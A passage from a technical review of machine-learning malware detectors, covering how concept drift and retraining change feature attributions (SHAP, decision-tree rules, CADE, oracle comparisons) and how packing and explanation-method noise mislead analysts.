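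The static features changed much less. Network domains received 24.4% of the credit in 2014 and 22.9% in 2018–2025, and none of the top five groups moved by more than about six percentage points. This is consistent with LAMDA's monthly lists, because one domain can replace another without changing the share that domains receive as a group. It suggests that an explanation saying the detector relies heavily on domain names stays true for longer than one naming a particular domain.

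Run-time features followed no steady trend. The share for domains fell from 16.4% to 7.1% and then rose to 20.8%. Domains would have appeared to be losing importance in a study that ended in 2017, and gaining it in one that compared only the first and last periods.

### The same files before and after an update

To isolate the effect of retraining, a researcher has to explain the same files with both the old detector and the new one. Fan, Shibahara and colleagues did this with Android apps from 2016 to 2018 in *Understanding Update of Machine-Learning-Based Malware Detection by Clustering Changes in Feature Attributions*. Their detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that used Drebin's features. Each update replaced the older six months of a year's training data with six newer months.

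They looked for features that went from unimportant to important or the reverse. If v₁ and v₂ are a feature's SHAP values before and after the update, they calculated

$$I=\frac{v_2-v_1\pm 0.01}{\min(|v_1|,|v_2|)+0.01},$$

with a plus sign if the value rose and a minus sign if it fell. A feature that goes from 0 to 0.05 scores 6, while one that goes from 0.50 to 0.55 scores only 0.12, although both gained the same amount. Fan and colleagues then grouped apps whose lists of strongly changed features overlapped by at least half, measured by Jaccard similarity, and kept the groups whose average prediction had changed.

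The researchers deliberately made some updates bad. One version of the new data held malware from only three large families, and another held only malware that more than 20 antivirus products recognised. The table gives the results of the second of three updates. Its values are areas under the ROC curve, the probability that a random malicious app scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Training data | Cross-validation | Later apps |
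|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.972 | 0.893 |
| New data, evenly sampled | 0.952 | 0.927 |
| New data from the latest month only | 0.954 | 0.951 |
| New malware from three families only | 0.969 | 0.898 |
| New malware that is easy to detect | 0.973 | 0.873 |

Cross-validation favoured the two updates that did worst on later apps. Changes in SHAP values gave a better warning. After the three-family update, the model missed one group of malicious apps that it had previously caught, and nine of the ten features whose SHAP values had changed most in that group now had values of exactly zero. Most of the nine were names of app components, including one from the payment company Alipay. The apps were the same, so the update alone invalidated the old explanation that they were malicious partly because they contained these components.

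Some of the useful changes were in low-ranked features. After one evenly sampled update, the verdict on a group of apps changed mainly because of functions for NFC, the short-range radio behind contactless payment. These functions ranked between 81st and 109th by SHAP value, so an analyst reading only the top 20 features would have missed them.

This is the cleanest evidence that retraining changes explanations, but it doesn't give a rate because Fan and colleagues discarded groups whose predictions stayed the same. Those groups include the cases most likely to mislead an analyst, in which the detector still flags a file but for a different reason. The researchers also treat SHAP values as comparable across detectors, although some SHAP software can assign different values to two sets of trees that make identical predictions. Training the forest twice on the same data with different random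 seeds would have shown how much the values vary from the seed alone, but they don't report doing so.

### Rules compared between time windows

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) used small decision trees because their rules can be read directly, without a separate explanation method. They took the six largest Windows families in EMBER2024, reduced the 2,568 features to ten, and trained new trees, at most six levels deep, for each time window. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "if this measure of randomness is above a threshold and that import is present, the file belongs to this family".

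The researchers calculated each feature's importance from the trees' rules. If two of a rule's three conditions concern a feature, the feature gets 2/3 from that rule. They added up each feature's fractions over all the rules and scaled the totals to sum to 1, which gave a profile of what the trees rely on. They then compared the profiles of consecutive windows in several ways and checked whether a change in the profile went with a change in accuracy in the next window.

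The set-up that worked best used two-month windows, trees that distinguish one malware family from another, and Pearson correlation to compare the profiles. Across the six families, the average rank correlation between profile similarity and the later change in accuracy was 0.419.

| Family | Files | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Berbew | 174,466 | 0.45 |
| Wacatac | 77,727 | 0.36 |
| Expiro | 74,339 | 0.81 |
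| Cosmu | 53,965 | 0.09 |
| Xmrig | 28,633 | 0.21 |
| Upatre | 25,296 | 0.59 |

The positive sign appears to mean that accuracy held up better when the new trees used the features in similar proportions to the old ones. This was the only set-up in which every family had a positive correlation, but the result is weak. If the windows covered EMBER2024's 16 months, each correlation rests on at most seven points. With seven points, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only Expiro's does. The researchers also picked this set-up as the best of many after seeing the results.

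Trees that distinguished a family from harmless files did worse. With two-month windows, the same measure of change had a correlation of 0.8 for Wacatac and −0.85 for Cosmu, so an alarm tuned on one family would have been unreliable for the other. Kalný and colleagues suggest that the stable features of harmless files hide changes in the malware. Shortening the window to two weeks reduced the best average correlation for these trees to 0.109. The researchers infer that drift builds up gradually, but short windows also contain fewer files, and trees trained on fewer files vary more by chance. They report that some families had few or no files in a single week.

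A different kind of rule-learning program reached an average of 0.329, and a method from Barbero and colleagues that leaves files unclassified if they are unlike those it learned from reached 0.230. Neither scored highest for every pair of families. For Wacatac and Expiro, Barbero's method reached 0.854 and the decision trees reached 0.361, so these two methods seem to detect different changes.

The trees don't depend on background data as SHAP does, but a rule that separates Wacatac from Expiro describes only how the two families differ. That rule can change without either family becoming less recognisable as malware. Some rules are also hard to read, because seven of the ten features are numbered buckets such as char_hash_13, which an analyst can't turn directly into a property of the file.

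### Whether explanations get worse

An explanation can change without getting worse. In the toy example, "because of domain A" and "because of the background service" each accurately described the detector at the time. None of these studies measured whether explanations lose quality on later files. Alharbi and Syed plan to measure this, and published their protocol in November 2026, before producing any results.

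Researchers plan to train detectors on the first 52 weeks of EMBER2024's Windows files and test them on the last 12, with 45,000 files a week. They will test whether an explanation is faithful to the detector by removing its highest-ranked features and measuring how quickly the detector's score changes. They will test whether it is stable by measuring how much the top features and their order vary across random seeds and small changes to the input. They will then compare the first and last test weeks. The stability test measures variation unrelated to time, which provides a kind of baseline that LAMDA's monthly distances lack.

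The protocol also includes a weekly alarm that can run on the attributions. It compares each week with a fixed reference period just before the test, so it can detect slow changes as they add up, which comparisons of consecutive months can miss. A separate score will measure how well the top features match the behaviours recorded for each file. Alharbi and Syed note that the recorded behaviours come from automatic tools and antivirus labels, so a good match would make an explanation plausible without proving it right.

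The test period may be too short to show much change in explanations. The first and last test weeks are only 11 weeks apart, and Joyce and colleagues found that detectors trained on EMBER2024 withstood several weeks of drift. Alharbi and Syed expect that the drift may be weak. If it is, they can test their drift alarms on the older BODMAS files, but they have no fallback for the question about explanations.

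## Investigations of why a detector failed

Some researchers have looked for the cause of a detector's decline by working backwards from its failures to find out which files it missed, which families they came from, and which features would have caught them. A back-test shows when a detector got worse, and a series of feature lists shows that its explanations changed, but neither gives the cause.

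### Comparing a detector with an oracle

In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) tested a linear detector that uses Drebin's features on a collection of Android apps from 2014 to 2018 in which Barbero and colleagues had already found drift. They rescanned the apps with VirusTotal, found 177 malware families, and kept the five largest. On those five, the detector's score declined over time much as it did on the full collection.

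The base detector learns from the first six months and never changes. For every later month, the researchers also train an "oracle", which learns from the same six months plus half of that month's apps, both malware and goodware. They test both detectors on the other half and calculate the gap between them,

$$d(t)=F1_{\text{oracle}}(t)-F1_{\text{base}}(t).$$

They then pick the three months in which the gap d(t) grew most from the month before. These were test months 25, 31 and 52, or July 2016, January 2017 and October 2018 if the collection starts in January 2014. For each month they count, by family, the malicious apps that the oracle caught and the base detector missed. Finally, they compare the weights that the two detectors gave to the features of the missed apps.

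The oracle's score is an upper bound, because its training half contains close relatives of the apps in the test half, much as in a shuffled test. The method also can't find every cause of failure, because when a family is hard to detect even with fresh examples, both detectors miss it and the gap between their scores stays small.

Chow and colleagues trained a second oracle on the month's malware without its goodware, to check whether changes in goodware had contributed to the decline. It did about as well as the first, so they conclude that those changes contributed little. *McNdroid*, which used a different collection, found that goodware had moved further from its 2013 values than malware had. Both findings can be right, because goodware can change a great deal and still score well below the detector's threshold.

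### What the detector missed

In month 25, the base detector missed one family that the oracle caught, Airpush. In months 31 and 52, it missed both Airpush and Dnotua, which the oracle caught. Airpush is an advertising library that malicious apps misuse, and the training data contained Airpush apps from the start. Dnotua didn't appear until month 31. Antivirus companies usually class it as riskware, software that may ask for full control of the phone or install other apps.

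When the researchers added Dnotua apps from months 31 to 36 to the base detector's training data, its performance improved substantially. It still dipped at times, which they attributed partly to Airpush. They don't say whether they removed the added apps from the test data. If they didn't, the scores for those six months are too high.

The table gives the weights of the top features in the missed apps, and the share of apps that contain each feature.

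| Missed family | Feature | Base weight | Oracle weight | All malware | Goodware | This family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dnotua | googletagmanager.com | 0.692 | 41.650 | 37.15% | 39.21% | 88.60% |
| Dnotua | Starts a background service | 0.613 | 33.972 | 22.97% | 6.09% | 87.96% |
| Dnotua | Appears in the app launcher | 13.307 | 3.612 | 99.09% | 99.44% | 100.00% |
| Airpush | market.android.com | 0.956 | 86.399 | 7.37% | 0.74% | 51.51% |
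| Airpush | googletagmanager.com | 0.785 | 21.608 | 37.15% | 39.21% | 64.32% |
| Airpush | play.google.com | 12.84 | 14.161 | 10.2% | 0.89% | 72.74% |

Unlike the toy detector with domain B, the base detector already had weights for all of these features, but most were close to zero. The largest weight it applied to the missed Dnotua apps was for appearing in the app launcher, which nearly every app does. That weight adds the same amount to almost every score, so it doesn't help distinguish malware from goodware.

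The paper's text doesn't match its tables in several places. It gives 37.15% as the share of harmless apps that contain googletagmanager.com, a domain for a Google tracking and advertising tool, but the table gives that figure for malware and 39.21% for harmless apps. If a tenth of apps are malicious, an app that contains the domain has about a 9.5% chance of being malware, slightly below average. An app that starts a background service has about a 30% chance. The text also describes googletagmanager.com as rare in malware families other than Airpush, although 88.60% of Dnotua apps contain it. It reports a 110% rise in the weight of play.google.com, but the two weights differ by about 10%.

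The domain googletagmanager.com can't have been enough to raise an alarm by itself. Chow and colleagues also trained a detector on only Dnotua apps and goodware, and the domain was consistently the top feature in its explanations. That detector flagged 3.78% of harmless apps, about a tenth of the share that contain the domain, so other features must have kept most harmless apps with the domain below the threshold. An analyst who read "flagged because of googletagmanager.com" would be right that the domain contributed most, but wrong to treat it as a sign of malware.

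### Which families changed

To measure change within families, the researchers trained a separate detector for each family on goodware and the family's first six months of apps, then tested it on all later apps. They didn't retrain the detectors, so retraining can't explain a fall in recall. The table compares recall with the overlap between the five most important features in the first and last months for which the paper lists them.

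| Family | Recall on its own later apps | Months compared | Top-five features in both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revmob | 100.0% | 1 and 31 | 2 |
| Dnotua | 98.72% | 31 and 52 | 4 |
| Dowgin | 84.00% | 1 and 31 | 2 |
| Airpush | 51.41% | 1 and 52 | 1 |
| Kuguo | 36.78% | 1 and 25 | 2 |

Chow and colleagues attribute the difference between Revmob and Airpush to their features. Revmob's two most important features, the addresses revmob.com and android.revmob.com, were the same in all three months examined. Only one of the five features listed for Airpush in month 1 was still listed in month 31. Four of the five listed in month 31 were still there in month 52, so most of the turnover came before month 31.

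The other families fit this account less well. Revmob, Dowgin and Kuguo each kept two features out of five, a Jaccard distance of 0.75, yet their recall ranged from 100% to 37%. For Revmob, it seems to have mattered that the surviving features were specific to the family. Kuguo's top feature also stayed the same in all three months, but it was a type of system message that many apps use.

A detector trained on early Dowgin apps caught 93.7% of later Kuguo apps, far more than the detector trained on early Kuguo apps, so the later Kuguo apps resembled malware seen before. Chow and colleagues describe the two families as very similar, and Dr.Web, the antivirus company whose descriptions they cite, treats both as adware. They take Kuguo's low recall as a sign of evolution, but the early Kuguo apps may have been too few or too unrepresentative to learn from.

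The feature lists are also weaker evidence than the recall figures, because the detector behind them may have changed. The appendix describes them as explanations of a detector trained on one family. But Revmob's list for month 31 includes googletagmanager.com and starting a background service, the same two features that had large weights in the oracles for catching Dnotua. A detector trained only on early Revmob apps and goodware would be unlikely to give either a large weight. If the lists came from the monthly oracles, retraining caused part of the change in them.

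The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of Revmob apps that contain revmob.com, first 100% and then 11.27%. The second is probably the share of all malware that contains the domain, because a domain found in only a ninth of Revmob apps could hardly explain perfect recall.

The evidence that Dnotua and Airpush were the main causes of the decline is good for this collection and this detector. It doesn't cover the other 172 families, though the decline on the full collection looked similar. Linear detectors are also unusually easy to investigate, and Chow and colleagues warn that retraining and explaining a complex detector many times may take too much computation. The method needs correct family labels for every month, so it can be used only after the fact.

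All five families are also adware or riskware, and whether such apps are labeled malware depends partly on policy. Many antivirus products flag apps that use older versions of the Airpush library because those versions advertise through notifications, which Google's rules forbid. Such an app could stop counting as malware without any change to its code, and an explanation of why it is malicious would then be out of date.

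### Files far from every known family

An oracle needs labels for new files. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, tried to find and explain unfamiliar files without them. CADE uses the labeled training files to learn a space in which files from the same family lie close together. A neural network compresses each file's features, 1,340 in the Android test, into seven numbers. Training penalizes each pair of files according to the distance d between them,

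$$\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}d^2 & \text{same family}\\ \max(0,\,m-d)^2 & \text{different families,}\end{cases}$$

where m is a fixed margin. Two files from one family are penalized for any distance at all, and two from different families only if they are closer than m. A second penalty makes the network keep enough information to reconstruct the original features.

CADE then measures how far a new file lies from the center of each family, relative to that family's usual spread. Suppose files in a family typically lie 1.0 from the center, give or take 0.2. A file at distance 1.5 scores 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and one at distance 2.0 scores 5. CADE flags a file as drifting if it scores above 3.5 for every family. Dividing by the spread allows more variation in a loose family than in a tight one.

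CADE explains a flagged file by looking for a small set of features that, when replaced with those of the most central training file in the nearest family, move the flagged file as close as possible to the family's center. More familiar methods look for changes that would move a file across a decision boundary. Yang and colleagues found that these methods do badly on drifting files, which are usually so far from the boundary that small changes have no useful effect.

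The evaluation of CADE used eight Android malware families, leaving out one at a time, training on the others, and checking whether CADE flagged the missing one. Its average F1 was 0.96, against 0.80 for Transcend, an earlier method that flags files unlike the training data. For one family, FakeDoc, changing the features that CADE chose as its explanation cut the average distance to the nearest family from 5.363 to 0.065. Changing the same number of random features left it at 5.422. This test favors CADE, which chooses features to reduce that distance, but 97.64% of the altered apps also ended up inside the known family's region. On a data set of network attacks, only 1.41% of the altered samples did.

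In one example, the family nearest to a FakeDoc app was GingerMaster, and CADE's explanation listed 42 features. The app contained 27 of them, including sending, reading and writing text messages. This makes sense because FakeDoc typically signs victims up for paid services by text message. But the explanation shows how the app differs from GingerMaster, not why the app is malicious. As with SHAP's background files, the explanation depends on the comparison, so adding a closer family to the training data would change the list even though the app is the same.

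CADE's learned space is also separate from the malware detector. He, Lei and colleagues argue in *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) that it therefore neglects the patterns the detector relies on.

Yang and colleagues distinguish files from new families, which CADE is mainly meant to find, from changed files in known families, but CADE didn't separate the two cleanly. When they left out the FakeInstaller family, CADE also flagged many later GingerMaster and Plankton apps, since the training data contained few early examples of either. They then tested CADE on 20,613 malicious Windows files from a security company. Its F1 was 0.97 with five known families and 0.87 with fifteen. Most of the false alarms were variants of known families, and some had moved further from their own family than files from new families had.

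Guldemir and colleagues repeated the Android test with the same eight families in *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025), and CADE did much worse, with an overall F1 of 0.62. Its F1 was 0.38 when FakeDoc was held out as the new family. That test had 132 FakeDoc apps and 636 apps from known families, so if CADE caught every FakeDoc app, it also flagged about 430 of the others. The same calculation for the other seven tests gives false alarm rates of 38% to 77% on known files, with all but one above 60%. Yang and colleagues calculated F1 as a simulated analyst worked down a ranked list, which may explain some of the gap between the two studies' scores. Either way, a flag from CADE can't be taken to mean a new family.

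Guldemir and colleagues' own method, which trains on triples of files and uses a different clustering step, scored 0.81 overall. In a second test with seven other families, it scored 0.99 for the Windows family Berbew but 0.51 for Sfone. That test had 3,218 Sfone files and 2,231 from known families, so a score of 0.51 means the method missed at least 42% of the Sfone files. New families can evidently lie close enough to old ones to go undetected.

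### A changed class or a misplaced boundary

A detector can make more mistakes because its training data describes malware incorrectly or, even if the data is accurate, because it drew a poor boundary between malware and goodware. *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines* (Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin, 2025) presents a system for telling these causes apart.

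It relies on drift alarms, which are statistical tests that go off when an error rate rises significantly. One alarm watches the detector's overall errors, and others watch its errors on malware and on goodware separately. The new part is a second layer of two models, one for each class. The malware model learns which malicious files the main detector classified correctly and which it got wrong, so it represents what the detector already recognizes as malware. The goodware model does the same for harmless files. An alarm on either model suggests that the class itself has changed. The combination of alarms gives the diagnosis:

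| Overall errors | Errors on one class | Recognition of that class | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | None | None | False alarm |
| None | None | Alarm | The class has changed, without harm so far |
| Alarm | Alarm | None | The boundary was misplaced |
| Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | The class has changed and is causing errors |

When only the class has changed, the system checks whether the main detector's average confidence in the changed files has fallen. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, means that the class is moving towards the decision boundary and errors will probably follow.

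Tripathi and colleagues first tested the system on the Drebin apps in date order, using only the permissions each app requests and discarding goodware until the classes were equal. The system attributed the early drop in accuracy to a misplaced decision boundary and later drops to real change in the malware. They suspected that discarding so much goodware had left too little training data, so they repeated the test with twice as much goodware as malware. The system then reported fewer boundary problems, and the same pattern appeared in a larger Android collection.

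That prediction is better evidence than their other check, which found no impossible combination of alarms in 5,000 runs. Their example of an impossible combination is a class change that is already causing errors while the alarm on overall errors is silent. The system defines harm by whether that alarm goes off, so this combination could hardly have occurred.

A misplaced boundary makes an explanation unreliable from the start, and later files only reveal the problem. Because nothing has changed, it isn't one of the four reasons for a changed explanation. An analyst who blamed the malware authors would look for a new disguise that doesn't exist.

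Tripathi and colleagues' system treats all malware as one class, so it can't distinguish new families from changes in old ones. They leave changes within a class to future work. They also assume that correct labels are available immediately, but in practice labels would arrive late and delay the diagnoses.

### New features or new weights

New malware contains new strings, which a detector with a fixed list of features can't use. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters, using Drebin's features and about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021, a tenth of them malware. They trained one detector on the first three months and never changed it. They retrained two others every month on the latest three months of apps, one with the 20,000 features chosen at the start and the other with a new set of 20,000 chosen each time.

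The detector that was never retrained got worse, but the other two performed almost identically for nearly seven years. Over that time, the number of distinct features in the collection grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any recent app, but these were enough to maintain performance. The result held for other types of detector, for smaller amounts of training data, and for Windows files from 2017 and 2018. The exception was DroidEvolver, which benefited from new features when it learned from its own verdicts.

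This agrees with the weights that Chow and colleagues found. The base detector already had the features for catching Dnotua and Airpush, and the oracles mainly gave them new weights. *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection* (2025) traces the drift to particular groups of features, as new ones appear and old ones become unreliable, and reports that removing the unstable groups isn't enough to restore good performance. This is also consistent with Chow and colleagues' finding, because removing a feature doesn't correct the weights of the rest.

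In the last three months of the Android test, the two retrained detectors had the same F1 scores on the same apps but shared only 644 of their 20,000 features. The features added in the updated set had, on average, about thirteen times the weight of those it dropped. Chen and colleagues didn't compare explanations, but the two detectors' explanations could hardly have been similar, because one's would have relied mostly on features that the other didn't have.

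### New families and changed old ones

Chow and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that both causes matter. Dnotua was a new family, and no detector trained on another family caught more than 1.17% of its apps. Explanations learned on the older families could still be correct for those families, but they didn't cover Dnotua. Airpush was already known, but a detector trained on its early apps missed nearly half of the later ones. An analyst who had learned what Airpush looked like from the early apps would have been looking for the wrong features.

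In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) look for changes within one Android malware family, so that new families don't affect the result. They divide the family's files into batches by date, group each pair of consecutive batches into clusters, and measure how tight and well separated the clusters are. A sudden change in that measure marks a point where the family has probably changed. Detectors retrained only at those points were generally within one percentage point of the accuracy of detectors retrained on a regular schedule. The method estimates when the family changed, but it doesn't identify the features responsible.

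A 2026 study by Guldemir and colleagues does try to identify them for known Windows families, as Alharbi and Syed describe. It scores how far each file has drifted and attributes that score to EMBER's static features. Separately, it uses a tool that recognizes capabilities in program code to compare what the drifting and non-drifting files can do. The two groups' capabilities differed clearly in some families but not in others. In the families without a clear difference, the files' outward features had probably changed more than what the programs do.

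Whether an app belongs to a new malware family or is a variant of an old one also depends on whose labels are used. Yang and colleagues left the Opfake family out of their Android test because antivirus products disagreed about which apps were Opfake and which were FakeInstaller. If they had kept it, the same app could have belonged to a new family under one product's labels and been a variant of a known family under another's.

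## Experiments that change the malware or the features on purpose

Field data mix several causes of change. In an experiment, a researcher can change one thing, hold the rest constant, and know what caused the result. However, the change may be unlike any that malware authors make.

### Rules learned before and after synthetic change

In *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, Jurečková and Jureček (2026) ran an automatic generator on six families of Windows malware to make altered variants. They kept only the variants that got past a detector trained on EMBER's features. They used RIPPER, a program that learns if-then rules, to produce one set for the original files and another for the altered ones.

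A rule is a list of conditions, such as "feature 3 equals 72 and feature 1 lies between 10 and 48". A file belongs to the family if it meets every condition of at least one rule. To compare two sets of rules, the researchers record which files each set recognizes and count the disagreements:

$$d(x,y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[x_i\neq y_i].$$

Here xᵢ is 1 if the first set recognizes file i and 0 otherwise, and yᵢ is the same for the second set. If the two sets give different results for 50 of 1,000 files, the distance is 0.05.

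This distance compares only the rules' decisions, so it can miss a change in the reasons for them. Suppose the old rule for the toy malware is "contacts domain A" and the new one is "runs a background service". If every file tested does both or neither, the distance is 0, although an analyst would read two completely different explanations. The researchers point out that an analyst can compare the two sets of rules to see which features changed. But they don't list the changes for any family, and they label the features f₁, f₂ and f₃ in the only set of rules they print.

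The researchers also measured the distance between rules learned on two random halves of each original family, a split-half control that LAMDA's monthly feature lists lacked. For Mokes, a program that installs other malware, this chance distance was up to 15 times smaller than the distance between original and altered files. The gap was smallest for Makoob, a spyware family.

The alarm threshold for each family is the midpoint between those two average distances. The researchers ran ten trials with each of eight feature counts, from 3 to 100, for a total of 80 trials per family.

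| Family | Original files | Altered files kept | Wrong decisions in 80 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agensla | 8,418 | 2,558 | 0 |
| Mokes | 2,216 | 2,058 | 0 |
| Taskun | 4,888 | 1,015 | 1 |
| Strab | 2,191 | 1,596 | 6 |
| Makoob | 2,414 | 626 | 13 |
| DCRat | 1,026 | 1,010 | 18 |

The 38 errors in 480 trials give the reported accuracy of 92.08%. Jurečková and Jureček don't separate false alarms from missed drift, so the alarm's usefulness is hard to judge. If every trial compared original files with altered ones, an alarm that always went off would score 100%. DCRat's 18 errors may be partly due to its small size, since each half of the original family provided only 513 files to learn from.

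### Does synthetic change resemble evolution?

The way the researchers selected the altered files gives reason to doubt this result. They kept only files that got past a detector, and that detector used much the same kind of static features as the rules. Every file in the altered set had therefore changed in a way that mattered to those features. Many real variants are still caught by a detector, and a family made up mostly of such variants would produce a smaller distance. The selection was also much stricter for some families than for others, with about one altered file kept for every five originals of Taskun but nearly one for every original of DCRat.

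The generator is meant to preserve a program's malicious function, so in Singh and colleagues' terms it imitates polymorphic evolution but not natural evolution. It also made the altered files for all six families, so the new rules may partly describe traces left by the generator. A test could apply the rules learned on altered Agensla files to altered files from the other five families. If the rules recognized those files too, they would be describing the generator.

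The results don't carry over to AI-rewritten malware either. This generator alters finished programs and isn't a language model, whereas PROMPTFLUX was meant to have a language model rewrite its own source code.

Real malware also changes in smaller steps and in many different ways, and comparing rules works less well on these changes. When Kalný, Jureček and Stamp compared rules across real two-month windows, they found only a weak link between changes in the rules and changes in accuracy. The synthetic experiment therefore shows that comparing rules can detect a large, known change, but not whether it would detect the changes in a malware family over an ordinary year.

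### Disguised code and static analysis

Researchers were altering malware to test detectors long before anyone trained a detector on EMBER. By 2007 they had tools that looked for what the code does instead of matching byte patterns. These tools used methods from formal software verification and were very effective on the malware of that time.

In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda tested static analysis tools against disguises designed to evade them, and the tools failed. They also proved that one component of their disguise is hard for any static analyzer to resolve, however sophisticated. They concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough to identify malware.

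An explanation that describes behavior can still stop holding when malware is rewritten. "This program contains code that does X" is a better reason than "this program contains these bytes", and it survives more kinds of rewriting. But a static tool can give that reason only if it can work out from the file what the code does.

### What detectors learn from packed files

Packing is the most common way to disguise malware, and Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues tested its effect in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020). They collected about 50,000 Windows programs, malicious and harmless, and ran them to find out which were packed. They then packed the whole collection with widely used commercial and free packers, which produced another 341,444 files. This let them change the packer while keeping the program inside the same.

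The researchers first trained a detector on packed malware and unpacked goodware. It raised many false alarms on packed goodware because it had learned to recognize packing. They then divided the packers into two groups and trained a detector on goodware packed with one group and malware packed with the other. That detector classified anything packed with the first group as harmless and anything packed with the second as malicious, regardless of what was inside. This deliberately created shortcut was easy to learn, as a classifier trained only to identify the packer had precision and recall above 99.99% for every packer.

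An attribution for this detector would name traces of the packer, and would mislead an analyst from the first day, without any drift.

The shortcut mostly went away when Aghakhani and colleagues balanced the training data. As they increased the share of packed goodware, spread evenly over the packers, false alarms and misses both stayed fairly low. This surprised them, since many experts assumed that packing destroys the information a static detector could use. Most packers leave some of the original file visible, such as the headers of archives stored inside the program. The detector used these remnants to separate the classes, although they had no necessary connection with malicious behavior.

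What the detector learned also didn't transfer to unseen packers. The researchers left one packer at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on programs packed with it.

| Packer left out of training | Packed goodware flagged as malware |
|---|---|
| tElock | 43.65% |
| PECompact | 47.49% |
| kkrunchy | 83.06% |

A detector trained on all the packers used in the laboratory missed 41.98% of the packed malware collected in the wild. Malware authors often prefer custom packers, so testing on wild malware is probably more realistic. When the researchers packed every file with strong encryption that hid all of the original, the detector couldn't tell malware from goodware at all. They also altered every malicious file that one of their balanced detectors had caught so that the detector missed it.

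In data from a security company, 75% of the malware and up to half of the goodware was packed. If a tenth of all files are malicious and half of the goodware is packed, learning that a file is packed raises the chance that it is malware from 10% to only about 14%.

Commercial products nevertheless treated packing as a strong sign of malware. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with Themida, which legitimate software companies use to protect their products, and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of these, 564 were flagged by more than ten antivirus products, and 553 by at least five of the six products that relied only on machine learning and static features.

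These mistakes can get into research because many researchers take their labels from VirusTotal. A rule that calls a file malware when four products flag it, as in the Android back-tests, would have mislabeled at least 92% of these harmless Windows programs. A detector trained on such labels would learn to treat packing as a sign of malware, and testing it on files labeled the same way would not reveal the error.

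### Explaining the same file twice

Other experiments leave the files unchanged and test the explanation method instead. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt four published neural networks and used six methods to explain their classifications. Two of the networks detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF documents, and one detects security flaws in source code.

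Three of the methods, SHAP, LIME and LEMNA, treat the detector as a black box. They make many altered copies of a file's features, score them with the detector, and fit a simple model to the scores. The other three, plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), work backwards through the network's weights. Integrated gradients add up the gradients on a path from an empty input to the real one.

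The researchers propose six criteria for judging explanations. Removing the features an explanation names should quickly lower the detector's score for its verdict, and the explanation should be short enough to read. The method should produce an explanation for every file, give the same result when repeated, run fast enough not to delay an analyst's work, and resist deliberate manipulation.

SHAP did badly on several of these tests, which matters because most measurements of explanation drift in malware use it. On the neural network that uses Drebin's features, the researchers removed the top-ranked features step by step and averaged the remaining score, so a lower number means a better explanation. SHAP got 0.891, LIME 0.580 and integrated gradients 0.446, so SHAP had evidently often ranked features highly that the network didn't need.

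The repeat test isolates the fourth reason an explanation can change, which is that the explanation method's output varies between runs. The researchers ran the method three times on the same files and detector, then measured what share of the top ten features (top 50 for the network that reads Android bytecode) any two runs had in common.

| Method | Drebin features | Android bytecode | PDF documents | Source code |
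|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.257 | 0.007 | 0.411 | 0.440 |
| LIME | 0.480 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| LEMNA | 0.421 | 0.016 | 0.304 | 0.416 |
| Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With Drebin's features, two SHAP runs on the same app shared two or three of their top ten, a Jaccard distance of about 0.85. LAMDA, which also used sampled SHAP on a neural network with Drebin-style features, found a distance of about 0.9 between consecutive months. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because LAMDA's lists combined 100 apps and five runs, which should average out some of the noise. Even so, the difference between repeat runs makes it harder to attribute LAMDA's monthly turnover to changes in the apps.

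SHAP and similar methods sometimes gave no usable explanation. They estimate which features matter by checking which altered copies of an app the classifier labels differently, and very few changes make a harmless app look malicious. Only 31% of harmless apps in the Drebin data met the researchers' threshold of having 5% of their altered copies labeled malicious. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every feature a value of zero.

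Warnecke and colleagues also measured how explanations change when only the detector changes. They trained three new networks, with one, two and three layers, to imitate the original's verdicts, and explained all the networks with LRP. LRP has no random component, so any difference must come from the networks. An imitation and the original shared about seven of their top ten features on the Drebin data, and between five and six on the PDF data. Retraining a detector to reproduce the same verdicts can therefore replace a third or more of an explanation. SHAP's explanations changed even more than this between runs on an unchanged detector.

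They recommend integrated gradients and LRP for anyone with access to the network. However, most malware detectors in use are made of decision trees, and neither method works on trees. None of the six methods resisted manipulation. Other researchers had already shown that altering an input can change its explanation without changing its verdict. That work mostly used images, and the yes-or-no features of an Android app are harder to alter without breaking the app.

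The more reliable explanations also exposed flaws in the training data of all four systems. The PDF detector relied partly on the number of boxes the size of US letter paper. The Drebin network was more likely to classify an app as harmless if it combined touchscreen support, a launcher icon and internet access, although these are common in malware too.

### Sanity checks on Android explanations

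In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) used five collections of Android malware and 10,000 harmless apps to compare five methods that explain a detector's decisions without looking inside it. The methods were LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, plus Anchor and LORE, which give rules instead of numbers. The detectors were mainly random forests that used 295 features, nearly all of them system functions and permissions. This team is different from the Fan and colleagues who studied detector updates.

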